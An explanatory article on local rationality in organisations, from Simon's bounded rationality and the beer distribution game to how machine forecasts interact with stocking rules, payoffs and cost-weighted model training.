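# Local rationality when people and algorithms make decisions together in organisations

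## What does local rationality mean?

In the study of organisations, local rationality describes a decision that makes good sense for the person or department making it but leaves the organisation as a whole worse off than it could have been. Suppose a factory uses 1,200 metal castings a year at a steady rate, and its purchasing manager's only task is to pay as little as possible for each one. The supplier charges $50 each for monthly deliveries of 100 and $47 each for a single yearly delivery of 1,200. The manager orders the year's supply at once and saves $3,600, but the warehouse now holds 600 castings on average instead of 50. If rent, insurance and tied-up money cost $10 a year per casting stored, the larger stock adds $5,500 to the factory's costs, leaving it $1,900 worse off than it would have been with monthly deliveries.

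This is a case of local rationality because it meets two conditions. First, the decision served the manager's goal well, given what the manager knew. The manager wanted a low price, knew the price list and picked the lowest price on it. Second, another joint policy, meaning a plan for all the units together, was available and would have served the organisation's own goal better. The factory could have chosen monthly deliveries, since it had the supplier, staff and figures it needed, although the figures were held in two departments.

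An alternative that requires perfect knowledge of the future does not count as "available". If it did, almost every decision would leave the organisation worse off than it could have been. The comparison also has to include the alternative's own costs. If purchasing and the warehouse needed $2,000 worth of meetings a year to agree on order sizes, the single yearly delivery would be the better arrangement.

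### Bounded rationality and satisficing

The idea grew out of the work of Herbert Simon, an American political scientist and economist who introduced the term "bounded rationality" in 1957. Simon was arguing against the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes this imaginary agent as one that has complete information about its options, foresees the consequences of each, and can solve any optimisation problem needed to find the best one. Bounded rationality replaces it with agents whose information, time and computing power are limited.

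Simon met the problem as a young researcher in Milwaukee in 1934–35. The city's school board and public works department ran the playgrounds jointly and quarrelled constantly over how to divide spending between maintenance and play supervision. In *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) recalled that the two heads seemed to agree on the programme's aims and did not seem to be competing for power. The simple answer in economics textbooks was to shift money from one activity to the other until the last dollar brought the same return in both. The officials could not do this because nobody could measure what a dollar spent on either activity produced. They were left with different pictures of a playground. The public works administrator saw a green space in a crowded city, while the recreation administrator saw a place where children played together under adult guidance.

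Simon calls this subgoal identification. When people cannot connect an organisation's broad goal to particular actions, they judge those actions by a narrower goal that they can connect to them. Their experience and position influence which goal they adopt. A small 1958 study by Dearborn and Simon gives this some support. Business executives read the same case about a company and named its main problem. Sales and accounting executives mostly named a sales problem, while manufacturing executives named a problem of internal organisation. The executives were reading a teaching case with no money at stake, so the study is evidence about what people notice, and only indirectly about what they decide.

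Simon argued that people choose under such limits by searching and satisficing. They don't start with a complete list of options, so they have to look for them, with some idea of how good an option ought to be. Satisficing means taking the first option that reaches this level and ending the search. For example, a homeowner who has settled on an acceptable price sells to the first buyer who offers it. The level changes with experience, rising when good offers are plentiful and falling when they are scarce. An optimiser would have to keep searching until the expected gain from one more offer equalled the cost of waiting for it, which requires estimates that the homeowner probably doesn't have. Simon allowed that satisficing with a well-adjusted level might match the optimum in the long run.

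Computers do not remove this difference. With Holt, Modigliani and Muth, Simon studied how a company should set production and employment when demand is uncertain. Solving the problem exactly required dynamic programming, a method for solving long chains of linked choices, and the calculations were often too large to carry out. The four therefore assumed that every cost was quadratic, meaning that its formula contained no power higher than a square. Under that assumption, the best rule is a simple linear formula, and the only information it needs about future sales is their expected level. The formula is optimal for a company with quadratic costs, but real companies' costs fit that assumption only roughly, so Simon claimed no more than a satisfactory result for them. In his account, management scientists find either the best answer for a simplified world or a good enough answer for a more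 realistic one, and neither approach is better in general.

Organisations also simplify decisions. They replace abstract goals with concrete subgoals and divide decisions among specialists, whose work they coordinate through communication and authority. Simon regarded large organisations as machinery for coping with problems too complex for any one mind. But this way of dividing goals and decisions also leaves the purchasing manager with a price target and no information about what happens in the warehouse.

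### How different fields use the term

Richard Cyert and James March, who worked with Simon at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, built local rationality into their theory of the firm in 1963. In *Cyert, March, and the Carnegie School*, Augier describes their firm as a coalition of people and groups who have different goals and bargain continually without ever arriving at one consistent set. According to *Content and process* (2023), a review of research in this tradition, such a firm can still function because it attends to conflicting goals one at a time, keeps spare resources that reduce competition between projects, and splits its decisions among units. This split creates local rationality because each unit handles only a few subgoals, or in the extreme case just one. Cyert and March called the result a "quasi-resolution" of conflict because the disagreements remain but the firm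 no longer has to settle them.

In this usage, local rationality is largely a convenience. A unit's manager has less to think about, and a disturbance in one unit is less likely to upset the others. Its drawbacks depend on how cleanly the work divides. *Content and process* notes that splitting up decisions eases coordination only where the task is modular, meaning that its pieces barely affect one another. Purchasing and storage are not modular, because the size of an order determines the size of the stock. The review also cites Henrich Greve's judgement that taking goals in turn makes decisions "easier, but possibly suboptimal".

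System dynamics, a method of simulating organisations as networks of linked decision rules, puts more weight on the results of locally rational decisions. *Rationality and Structure in Behavioral Models of Business Systems* (Morecroft, 1983) calls decision-making "intendedly rational" when it makes sense given the decision-maker's premises, and traces failures of the whole organisation to the way the rules connect. In marketing research, *Locally Rational Decision Making* (Glazer, Steckel and Winer, 1992) uses "locally rational" to describe managers who concentrate on the parts of a decision their information describes most clearly, even when other parts matter more to success.

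Accident researchers, among them David Woods, Richard Cook and Sidney Dekker, use the term differently. They ask why a competent pilot, nurse or technician did something that looks foolish after the accident, and they answer by reconstructing the situation as that person saw it. EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for the safety of air navigation, made this one of ten principles for its industry. Its white paper *Systems Thinking for Safety* says that people "do things that make sense to them given their goals", their understanding of the situation and their focus of attention at that time. The white paper contrasts the few seconds in which a controller acts with the days that investigators later spend on those seconds, using tools and facts that the controller never had. It also warns against judging people only by the official goals of the system, since they may have been pursuing different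 ones. EUROCONTROL's *Systems Thinking Learning Cards* (2014) advise investigators to ask what the person knew at the time and to collect several people's accounts of the same event.

This principle explains why people act as they do without judging the results. Psych Safety's *Local Rationality*, a guide for practitioners, says that finding an action understandable does not mean finding it correct, and that the person may still be accountable for it. It also rejects the idea that there was a hidden right decision that a fully rational person would have found. The organisational senses of local rationality cannot go that far, because saying that a department's choice harmed the whole requires comparing it with another course of action. EUROCONTROL's white paper includes a remark by the organisational theorist Russell Ackoff that improving every part of a system separately can make the whole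 perform worse. But it puts this remark under the heading of system focus and uses the name "local rationality" only for the point about perspective.

The accident researchers' warning about hindsight still matters for the comparison. In 2009 US Airways flight 1549 lost power after striking birds near New York, and its captain landed on the Hudson River. Psych Safety reports that in later simulations the aircraft got back to LaGuardia airport if the crew turned round immediately, but crashed when a realistic 35 seconds was added for making the decision. An immediate return worked better in the simulations, but no crew could have carried it out. In the factory example, monthly deliveries count as a better policy because someone could have worked out the storage bill before placing the order. If the warehouse rent had doubled without warning in June, the higher bill would not be evidence against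 a decision made in January.

### Errors, private interests and limited minds

Three other explanations for a bad result are easy to confuse with local rationality, and each calls for a different response.

The organisational senses of local rationality exclude plain error. If the purchasing manager means to order 1,200 castings and types 12,000, the mistake harms the manager's own goal as well as the factory, since nobody wanted to pay for the extra 10,800. Better checking would catch this slip but not the problem with the yearly order, which would pass any check of the purchasing department's work. An accident researcher would treat the slip much like any other conduct, and ask what the screen looked like and how hurried the manager was. The accident-research sense is therefore much wider than the organisational ones and covers most mistakes.

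Conflict of interest is another. A manager who orders in bulk because the supplier pays a secret commission is pursuing a private goal that the factory did not assign. Oliver Williamson, an economist who trained at Carnegie, treated this separately in the theory of the firm. According to Augier, he took bounded rationality from Simon and added opportunism, or "self-interest seeking with guile". Pondy (1967), in *Organizational Conflict*, made a related distinction between bargaining among interest groups and friction between units that simply have to work together. The Milwaukee officials, at least as Simon remembered them, are an example of the second.

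Real cases are often mixed. *Content and process* reports, from a study by Joseph and Wilson, that when Motorola developed a new technology, the head office and the division in charge of it saw an opportunity, while one of the older units saw a threat. An outsider would struggle to say how much of that was honest belief and how much was self-protection. Bonuses also make cases hard to classify. A manager who knows about the storage bill but orders in bulk because the factory pays a bonus for low prices is doing what the factory asked. Both conditions for local rationality hold, and the fault lies in the target. A rough test would be to show the manager the full costs and reward a low total. This would change the order if the manager had been following the price target, but not if the manager was taking a secret commission.

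Bounded rationality is the hardest concept to separate from local rationality because it often produces it. The homeowner who accepts the first good offer is boundedly rational but not locally rational, since there is no organisation with another department that the choice could harm. The reverse case, in which rationality is local but much less bounded, matters more. If the purchasing manager had a computer that could compare every supplier in the world in a second, the manager's rationality would be far less bounded, but the target would still be the price of a casting. The computer would recommend the yearly delivery, or find an even cheaper offer for two years' supply. Giving one department more computing power does not remove local rationality if the department's goal and its view of the costs stay as narrow.

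### Predictions, decisions and measures

Suppose the factory installs software that estimates how many castings it will need next month. The estimate is a prediction, and the factory makes a decision when it commits to ordering a certain number of castings. The same prediction can support different decisions. A forecast of 100 castings might justify an order of 100, or of 120 if a shortage would halt the production line. With the quadratic costs that Simon and his colleagues assumed, the rule requires no information about future demand beyond its expected value. When running short costs much more than having a few too many, the decision-maker also needs to know how far off the forecast is likely to be.

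An objective is the quantity that a person's or program's decisions are meant to raise or lower. The software's objective might be a small average gap between forecast and actual use. The purchasing manager's objective is a low price, and the factory's is profit. All three can be reasonable, but achieving one does not guarantee achieving another.

Many organisations have a person who can review, change or reject a machine's recommendation before anyone acts on it. This arrangement is usually called "human in the loop". The person may not have the time or the facts to use this power well. People also sometimes follow a machine's advice when other evidence in front of them shows it to be wrong, a tendency that researchers call automation bias.

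Metrics divide in a similar way. A process metric measures how well one step is done, such as the software's forecast error or the buyer's purchase price. Outcome metrics, such as lost sales or total cost, measure what the organisation ultimately cares about. In the factory, the yearly delivery lowers the purchase price from $50 to $47 a casting but raises the full cost, including storage, from $50.42 to $52.

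## How do sensible decisions in separate departments add up to a bad result?

In the castings example, the purchasing manager's choice was enough to cause the loss, and a different choice could have avoided it. Departments are often more closely linked than that. The result of one department's choice may depend on what another department chooses, so neither can improve the outcome alone.

### Departments that share a goal

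Sensible decisions in separate departments can add up to a bad result even when nobody's interests conflict. *Economic Theory of Teams* (Marschak and Radner, 1958) studies organisations whose members all want the same result but have different information. The economist Theodore Groves contrasts such a team with an organisation whose employees may pursue their own goals, particularly when its leaders lack the information to monitor them.

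Imagine a furniture company with a sales department and a workshop. Under the old plan, the workshop builds standard tables and the sales staff sell them from a catalogue. Under a new plan, the staff would sell custom tables and the workshop would build them to each customer's measurements. The company earns $2 million a year if both departments keep the old plan and $3 million if both switch. If only one switches, the company earns nothing, because either the staff sell tables the workshop can't build or the workshop waits for measurements that never arrive.

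| | Workshop keeps the old plan | Workshop switches |
|---|---|---|
| **Sales keeps the old plan** | 2 | 0 |
| **Sales switches** | 0 | 3 |

Both managers know these figures and want the company to earn as much as possible. While the workshop keeps the old plan, the company earns 2 if the sales manager keeps it too, and nothing if the sales manager switches. The workshop manager faces the same choice. So each department is doing the best it can given what the other is doing, yet the company earns 2 when it could earn 3.

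A manager who is unsure whether the other department will switch can work out how likely that must be for switching to be the better choice. If the sales manager thinks the workshop will switch with probability p, switching earns 3p on average and staying earns 2(1 − p), so switching is better only when p is above 0.4. After years of the old plan, a manager who has heard nothing from the other department has little reason to think p is that high. A conversation would settle whether the other department will switch, and it would pay for itself within a year if it cost less than 1.

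Team theorists call a set of decisions "person-by-person optimal" when no member can improve the team's result by changing only their own decision. Radner proved in 1962 that such decisions are also the best for the team if one member's actions do not affect what another member knows and the team's costs form a smooth bowl with a single lowest point. The furniture company's earnings have a different shape. They peak at each plan and are lower in between, so a department that moves away from a plan alone reduces them.

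Differences in information make the problem harder. Suppose customers want made-to-measure tables in only half of all years, and only the sales manager can tell in advance which ones. In the other years the new plan earns nothing, even if both departments adopt it. Without a message from sales, the workshop has to do the same thing every year. Always building to order would earn the company 3 in half the years and nothing in the rest, an average of 1.5, which is less than the 2 it earns every year under the old plan. If the sales manager can tell the workshop what kind of year is coming, the company earns 3 in the good years and 2 in the others, an average of 2.5. The message is therefore worth up to 0.5 a year. If sending it would cost more than that, the old plan is the best policy available, so the company has no local rationality to correct.

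These calculations assume that managers know the whole table of payoffs and can find the best joint plan in it, but real managers seldom have such a table.

### How organisations simplify their decisions

Morecroft, whose work in system dynamics treats business decisions as sensible given their premises, starts with a magazine publisher that goes out of business while its revenue and circulation are at record levels. The subscription price affects circulation, which affects how much advertisers will pay. To set the price well, someone would have to predict how readers, competitors and advertisers would respond, and how those responses would affect the publisher's finances. Each of the publisher's separate policies makes sense, but together they cause losses that nobody planned and drive it out of business.

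Morecroft uses "factoring" to mean the division of decisions that Simon described. Each department gets a few options, a simple goal and a small part of the available information, and its manager has little incentive to look beyond them.

Authority and company culture also influence what people take for granted. In Morecroft's example, the president of a company with a fast-growing product line insisted on personally approving all capital spending. Orders had to pile up before anyone could justify new equipment. In a simulation of that company, this caution could make sales stagnate in a potentially enormous market.

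Routines determine in advance which facts a decision will use. For example, a company might raise its prices each year by the same percentage as its costs have risen. This takes almost no effort, but it can hurt the company when a competitor suddenly cuts prices. Even after an organisation has simplified a decision in all these ways, the people making it need time to collect and absorb information, and they can keep only a limited amount in mind.

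### Testing the rules separately and together

Such shortcuts work as long as the rest of the organisation behaves roughly as the decision-maker expects. Morecroft proposed two ways of finding where they fail. In one, premise description, the modeller examines each decision rule in a simulation model and records what information it uses, what it leaves out, and which target, routine or habit of authority explains the omission. The modeller judges what is missing by comparing the rule with a fully informed decision.

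The other method compares two kinds of simulation. A partial-model test runs one decision rule alone in a simple setting to check that it serves its local goal. A whole-model test runs all the linked rules to see what they produce together. If each rule does well alone but the whole model does badly, the problem comes from how the rules are connected.

In stock control, for example, a manager who corrects shortages quickly will bring stock to its target sooner if production can respond at once. If the factory first has to hire workers, which takes four to six weeks, the same quick corrections make stock swing above and below the target and delay its return to balance. The manager's rule is the same in both cases, but it relies on production responding quickly, which the hiring delay prevents.

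Morecroft's main demonstration is a 14-equation model of a sales force. He cut it down from a model of a vendor of advanced office equipment, which had more than 100 equations and drew mostly on interviews and roundtable discussions. In the small model, market planning managers promise their superiors a level of monthly sales based on past sales, weighted towards recent months. They add a 5% safety margin and set the result as the salespeople's objective. Salespeople who meet the objective work a standard 130 hours a month. Those who fall behind for several months work overtime, up to 40% above the standard.

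The model also includes motivation, which nobody in the model sets directly. Long hours and missed objectives lower motivation over about three months. On a scale from 0 to 1, a fall to 0.8 does little harm, but a fall to 0.4 cuts selling effort by 35%.

Morecroft then raises the work needed for each sale from 60 hours to 90. This could happen when a company has sold a new technology to all the customers who were easy to convince. Sales immediately fall by a third.

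The overtime rule works when the objective is fixed and motivation is left out. Salespeople raise their overtime from 10% to almost 40%, mostly within two months, and win back about half of the lost sales. The objective-setting rule also works in isolation. With overtime held at 10%, managers lower the objective by more than 60% of the drop in sales within a year. They move slowly because sales might recover and because they need a convincing story to reduce their promise to the executives without losing face.

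When Morecroft links the two rules and includes motivation, the same change in the market leaves the sales force working well below its potential for more than two years. Sales fall in month 4, and overtime stops them falling further for a while. But because of the extra effort, the managers see only part of the market's decline, so they lower the objective more slowly than in the separate test. The salespeople work long hours and still miss the objective, and their motivation drops. By month 10 they sell less than a well-motivated sales force would without overtime.

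Sales have meanwhile begun to fall again. The managers see only the sales figures, which don't show whether the market is harder or the sales force is tired. They continue to lower the objective cautiously, which would normally keep useful pressure on the staff but now wears them down further. Sales do not recover until after month 20, when the objective has fallen far enough to give the salespeople some relief.

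The two rules work for ordinary changes but fail when the change is large. If each sale takes 20% longer instead of 50%, the salespeople work some overtime, the managers gradually relax the objective, and the slump never happens.

Morecroft also changed what the managers knew. If they knew about staff motivation and acted on it, the slump became much less likely. If they had instant, detailed knowledge of the market and used it to renegotiate their promises, they avoided the slump. No real manager has instant knowledge of a market, so the second change is a poor standard for judging managers. Finding out how worn down the staff are is much more practical, which makes the slump a plausible case of local rationality.

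The model can't show how common such slumps are. Its result depends heavily on how sharply motivation falls and how much effort falls with it, and Morecroft assumed both. The journal version, *Rationality in the Analysis of Behavioral Simulation Models* (1985), presents the method mainly as a way to explain how a model's assumptions produce its results.

Morecroft (1981) had made a similar comparison in *System Dynamics*, using Jay Forrester's model of an electronics manufacturer, the company whose president controlled capital spending. Its marketing department receives a fixed share of revenue and hires as many people as that share will pay for. Its capacity managers order equipment when deliveries take longer than the company's target. Customers order less when they have to wait.

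With unlimited supply, the marketing rule makes orders grow exponentially. The capacity rule, tested separately, meets a sudden 50% rise in orders after about 14 months. In the whole model, growth falters after 18 months and the company then shrinks. The capacity managers expand only after delivery times have become long. The delays put customers off, and the loss of orders reduces the marketing budget.

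This comparison is less clean than the one for the sales force because Morecroft changed the capacity rule before the final run. In the changed rule, the delivery target drifted towards what the company had recently achieved, and managers needed stronger evidence before ordering equipment. He regarded the underlying logic as unchanged and presented the decline as an extreme case. But part of the decline may come from the weaker rule, since the separate test used the original one.

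### When information directs attention to the wrong thing

In both of these models, managers do harm because they lack information about another part of the company. Extra information can also do harm. *Locally Rational Decision Making*, by Glazer, Steckel and Winer, reports an experiment using a strategic market simulation game. Players' overall performance could suffer when easily available information led them to focus on less important parts of a decision, even though they had not misinterpreted it. Similarly, a product manager who receives a detailed weekly report on advertising and nothing on distribution will probably spend the week on advertising, even if half the shops have run out of the product.

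In an earlier paper, *The Formation of Key Marketing Variable Expectations*, the same researchers found that players in a simulated competitive market generally used all the relevant information available to forecast market size, competing products and average prices, although their forecasts were biased. People can therefore use the available facts well and still spend too much effort on the wrong part of a decision.

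Information can change people's goals. In *Competitor Orientation*, Armstrong and Collopy (1996) asked 1,016 people to make pricing decisions. When they saw a competitor's profits, more than 40% were willing to give up some of their own company's profits to beat or harm the competitor. The same paper followed 20 large American firms over half a century and found that those aiming for market share earned less and were less likely to survive than those aiming directly for profit. The comparison of firms is weaker evidence that goals caused the difference, because firms with different goals probably differed in other ways too.

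More information can also help managers. Van Bruggen, Smidts and Wierenga (1998) found in *Improving decision making by means of a marketing decision support system* that such a system helped people identify the variables that mattered and make better decisions about them. It was especially useful to less analytical people and to people under little time pressure. A tool that shows managers the causes of profit can therefore correct the kind of distraction that Glazer and his colleagues observed.

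### The beer game

The simulations and market games do not show how people behave when several manage one system together. Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, tested this with the "beer distribution game", a board game that MIT developed to teach management students. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, the players fill incoming orders from stock and order more beer from the next player up the chain, except the factory, which brews its own. Orders and deliveries take time, so a player normally waits three or four weeks for new beer.

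The players form a team in Marschak and Radner's sense. They have one goal, to keep the team's total cost low, and each puts a dollar into a pot that goes to the team with the lowest cost. But they aren't allowed to talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers order. Each week, a case in stock costs 50 cents, and a case a player owes but can't deliver costs a dollar. Customers order four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week from then on.

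Sterman thought that players would decide how much to order by anchoring and adjustment, which means starting from a familiar number and changing it to suit the circumstances. He expressed this as a rule:

*order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × beer already on order)*

The order can't fall below zero. Expected demand is the anchor. The number α is the share of any shortage that the player tries to correct each week, and β is the share of the beer already on order that the player takes into account, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (counting all of it). Sterman called the rule locally rational because it uses only information the player has to hand and requires no understanding of the whole chain.

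The value of β makes a large difference. Suppose a player expects demand of eight cases a week, wants 12 in stock and has none. Eight cases are already due to arrive in each of the next three weeks, and new orders will arrive after that. A player who corrects half the shortage each week, and ignores beer on order, will order six extra cases three weeks running, or 18 extra cases for a shortage of 12. A player who counts the beer on order will order six extra, then three, then one and a half, and won't overshoot. Sterman compares the first player to a diner who orders another meal each time the waiter passes, because the first meal hasn't arrived.

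His results come from 11 games with 44 players, including students and business executives. The rule explained 71% of the variation in a typical player's orders. The average β was 0.34, so players ignored about two-thirds of the beer they had already ordered. Their orders also grew at each step away from the customer, although customers never ordered more than eight cases.

| Position | Highest weekly order (average, in cases) | Average cost | Benchmark cost |
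|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 15 | $383 | $46 |
| Wholesaler | 19 | $635 | $50 |
| Distributor | 27 | $630 | $54 |
| Factory | 32 | $380 | $54 |
| Whole team | | $2,028 | $204 |

The benchmark is the lowest cost Sterman could reach in a computer simulation by giving all four positions the same rule with better settings. The simulated players had no more information than the real ones. The best setting for both α and β was 1, so each simulated player corrected the whole shortage every week but counted all the beer on order.

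The comparison is a little unfair to the players, because Sterman chose the settings that worked best for this change in demand, which the players couldn't have foreseen. But he also had records of 48 games and discarded those with too many accounting errors. Those games tended to have the highest costs, so leaving them out favoured the players. The choice of settings seems unlikely to explain a tenfold gap.

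Much depended on the person, as two of the factory players show. In a team called Grizzly, the factory player ignored beer on order entirely. When the distributor's orders rose from four cases to 20, this player's rose to 50, and the factory later had 69 cases in stock with almost no demand for them. In the Suds team, the distributor's orders rose even higher, to 50, but the factory player counted the beer already in production and raised output by less than the increase in the distributor's orders.

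It is debatable how much of this is local rationality. A player who orders the same beer three times raises their own costs as well as the team's, so part of the loss is a mistake. But the next player up the chain sees what looks like a surge in demand, sensibly orders more, and then has too much stock when the orders stop. That player may have made no mistake given the information available.

The players mostly blamed the customers. Demand had risen once and stayed level, but when Sterman asked the players afterwards to draw it, most drew a large rise followed by a collapse, and some refused to believe the true pattern. Many said they needed better forecasts. Sterman replied that even a perfect forecast would not stop a player who ignored beer already on order from ordering too much.

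A later experiment supports him. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, told every player how likely each level of customer demand was and removed the usual operational causes of instability. Orders still swung more widely further up the supply chain, a pattern called the bullwhip effect.

Sterman found a similar pattern in American industry between 1947 and 1987. Output of consumer goods typically varied by about 6% around its long-run trend, while output of materials varied by 10%. Other causes could produce this difference, and Sterman doubted that real managers forget their own orders. He thought it more likely that firms can't see what their competitors have ordered or started to build, so together they build too much.

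### What dividing up decisions makes possible

Despite these cases, Morecroft's account suggests that organisations have good reason to divide their decisions. To plan production in a fully rational way, a manufacturer would have to know every potential customer's circumstances, every retailer's stocks and sales plans, every supplier's and competitor's production plans, and the state of its own equipment and workforce. It would then have to calculate the cost of each possible plan. No person can do this, but ordinary people run manufacturers, often successfully, because each of them has to solve only part of the problem.

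The beer game gives a rough idea of how little money may be lost by dividing decisions between positions. Like the real teams, the simulated team that spent $204 had four separate decision-makers who couldn't communicate. Putting one well-informed person in charge of the whole chain could have saved at most another $204, since costs can't fall below zero. Real teams spent $1,824 more than the simulated team because they used the simple rule badly, so using it better in each position would have saved far more than merging the four positions.

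The furniture company is different because neither department can reach the better plan without the other. Coordination would gain the company 1 a year, and a single conversation might be enough to secure it. The sales force falls in between. Its separate rules handle moderate market changes without help, so its managers would have to weigh the cost of constantly monitoring morale against the risk of an occasional two-year slump.

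## What changes when a machine supplies the prediction?

Many of Sterman's beer game players thought that better forecasts would have prevented their problems. Machines can now supply better forecasts in many businesses, but a predictive model is local in much the same way as a purchasing department. Its developers choose a target to predict, a way of scoring errors and a set of past records. Training then adjusts the model to minimise its average error on those records. A model can do very well by this standard even if its target, scoring or records don't match what the organisation wants.

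An algorithm can do serious harm when what it predicts differs from what the organisation needs to know. *The Optimization Trap* (Jemielniak, 2026) describes a case that Obermeyer and colleagues documented in 2019. A widely used health-care algorithm gave patients risk scores, which determined who would get additional care. Its developers used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for the patient's need for care. Providers had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill patients of other races, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. More accurate cost predictions would have reproduced this spending gap more closely.

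A model's predictions also depend on how its developers score its errors. Suppose a customer orders nothing in nine weeks out of ten and 100 units in the tenth. If the developers score the model on the square of its errors, its best single prediction is the mean, which is 10 units. If they score it on the absolute size of its errors, the best prediction is the median, which is zero. Neither prediction is enough for the supplier to decide how much to keep in stock.

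A model can make wrong predictions because the records it is trained on leave things out. A shop that sells out of bread at noon records its morning sales but not the customers who wanted bread in the afternoon. A model trained on those sales will predict too little demand. If the shop then bakes too little bread, next year's records will appear to confirm the prediction.

Cleaner data would help with the bread but not with every problem of this kind. In *The formal rationality of artificial intelligence-based algorithms and the problem of bias*, Nishant, Schneckenberg and Ravishankar (2024) use the sociologist Max Weber's distinction between formal rationality, which is correct calculation by fixed rules, and substantive rationality, which judges results by wider values. They argue that algorithms have only the formal kind and can therefore decide badly even when the data are largely free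 of bias.

### Predictions and payoffs

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) separates a decision into prediction and judgement. Prediction means estimating which situation will arise, while judgement, in the paper's narrow sense, means working out what each action would be worth in each situation. A bank that is certain a card payment is honest will approve it. If the bank is unsure, it also has to know how much it would lose by refusing an honest customer and by paying a thief. Similarly, if a scan shows that a mass in the liver has a 66.6% chance of being benign and a 33.3% chance of being malignant, a doctor still has to weigh the harm of an unnecessary biopsy against the harm of a missed cancer.

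In their model, a perfect prediction can be worth nothing without judgement. For example, a clothes shop's usual range earns $6,000 in any summer. A new range would earn either $10,000 or nothing, depending on how well it suits the weather. Hot and cool summers are equally likely. The manager hasn't worked out how the new range would sell in either kind of summer, and gives it a 40% chance of success in each.

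| What the manager has | Average earnings |
|---|---|
| Neither forecast nor judgement | $6,000 |
| A perfect weather forecast | $6,000 |
| Judgement about both kinds of summer | $6,640 |
| Both | $7,600 |

With only a forecast, the manager expects the new range to earn $4,000 whatever the weather, and so keeps the usual one. With only judgement, the manager switches if the new range turns out to suit both kinds of summer, which has a 16% chance. If it suits just one, switching would earn $5,000 on average, which is still too little to justify the change. With both, the manager can choose the new range whenever it suits the coming summer. The forecast therefore adds $960 when the manager also has judgement, and nothing otherwise. This is called complementarity, where two changes are worth more together than the sum of their separate values.

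Judgement also takes time in the model, and a forecast saves some of that time because the manager can ignore the summer that isn't coming. Whether better judgement makes the forecast more valuable therefore depends on how hard judgement is. If it is extremely slow, the manager is better off keeping the usual range and ignoring the forecast. If it is moderately difficult, better judgement makes the forecast more valuable. If it is very easy, the manager would study both summers anyway, and improving judgement further makes the forecast less valuable.

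Agrawal and colleagues assume that only people can judge payoffs, which was more reasonable in 2019 than it is now. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) treats training language models on human feedback as a way of building preferences into the machine. But people's ratings are again a chosen target, and Gans shows that if they differ from what people want, this training can magnify the error.

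The 2019 model also has a single decision-maker, so it doesn't cover payoffs spread across an organisation, as they were in the castings factory.

### The right forecast with the wrong rule

A stocking decision shows how much the step from prediction to action can cost. A shop orders a perishable product once a week. This week's forecast is 100 units, and actual demand follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on that number. The standard deviation, which measures how far demand typically is from the forecast, is 20. The shop loses 9 on each unit of unmet demand and 1 on each unit left over.

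The obvious policy is to order the mean, 100. To see why this is a poor choice, consider adding one more unit to an order. The extra unit saves 9 if demand turns out to be higher than the order, and costs 1 if it doesn't. It is worth adding as long as

*9 × (chance that demand exceeds the order) > 1 × (chance that it doesn't)*

The two sides are equal when the chance that demand does not exceed the order is 90%. The best order is therefore the 90th percentile of demand, which is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, or about 126 units.

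The expected cost follows from the average surplus and the average shortage. Let σ be the standard deviation and z the number of standard deviations by which the order exceeds the mean. Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve to the left of z, and φ(z) is the height of the curve there. For a normal distribution:

*average surplus = σ × [φ(z) + zΦ(z)]*

*average shortage = σ × [φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))]*

Multiplying the surplus by 1 and the shortage by 9, then adding them, gives

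*expected cost = σ × [10φ(z) + z(10Φ(z) − 9)]*

If the shop orders the mean, z is 0 and φ(z) is 0.399, so the cost is 3.99σ. If it orders the 90th percentile, Φ(z) is 0.9, so the second term disappears. Here φ(z) is 0.1755, so the cost is about 1.755σ.

Now suppose the shop buys a machine that halves the standard deviation to 10.

| Forecast | Order | Average shortage | Average surplus | Expected cost |
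|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, ordering the mean | 100 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 80 |
| Old, ordering the 90th percentile | 126 | 0.9 | 26.6 | 35 |
| New, ordering the mean | 100 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 40 |
| New, ordering the 90th percentile | 113 | 0.5 | 13.3 | 18 |

Using the new forecast with the old rule costs 40, which is more than the shop would have paid if it had kept its old forecast and ordered the right percentile. The forecasting team has halved its error and has good reason to be pleased. The buyer may also be acting sensibly, because if the software displays only the number 100, the buyer can't work out that 113 would be better. With the old forecast, the better rule more than triples the average surplus, so a stockroom manager whose bonus depends on keeping surplus low would have good reason to oppose it.

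The size of the loss depends on the costs. The shop loses nothing by ordering the mean if a missing unit costs the same as a surplus unit. The calculation also requires the shop to estimate the cost of disappointing a customer, which is usually harder than counting unsold goods.

The two improvements here overlap, unlike the weather forecast and the manager's judgement. The new forecast alone saves 40 and the new rule alone saves 45, but together they save 62. A better forecast leaves less uncertainty for the rule to guard against, so prediction and judgement aren't always complements.

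### Building the costs into the model

The shop could instead have trained its model to output the 90th percentile. Gans asks when an organisation should put its costs into training like this, and when it should train the model to give accurate probabilities and apply the costs afterwards. He studies decisions with two possible outcomes. The rule for these is to act when the probability of the outcome is at least

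*cost of acting needlessly ÷ (cost of acting needlessly + cost of failing to act)*

With costs of 1 and 9, the threshold is 10%. This matches the stocking rule, where the shop keeps adding units until the chance of selling the next one falls to 10%.

A repair company has to decide whether its technicians should carry a spare pump. Carrying a pump that isn't needed costs 1, and not having one that is needed costs 9. Out of 100 jobs, 50 have a 2% chance of needing the pump and 50 have a 16% chance. A model that separates the two kinds lets technicians take a pump only on the riskier jobs. On average, they carry 42 unneeded pumps and miss one that they need, at a total cost of 51.

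Developers could try to get the same result by making missed pumps count more heavily in training. If training were perfect, both methods would lead to the same decisions. But developers usually limit a model's complexity, which pulls its predictions towards the average. Gans argues that weighting the errors can also reduce the benefit, in training, of telling cases apart. If the underlying estimates shrink to 8.5% and 9.5%, both fall below the threshold, so the technicians never take a pump and the cost rises to 81. Adjusting the threshold later cannot fully restore the difference between the jobs once the model has blurred it.

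Gans proves that accurate probabilities are at least as good for every decision of this type, but only if weighting reduces the reward for telling cases apart. He notes that some common weights may increase that reward. Probabilities are also easier to reuse. If the cost of carrying a pump rose from 1 to 3, the company could raise its threshold to 25%, whereas a model with the old costs built in would need retraining.

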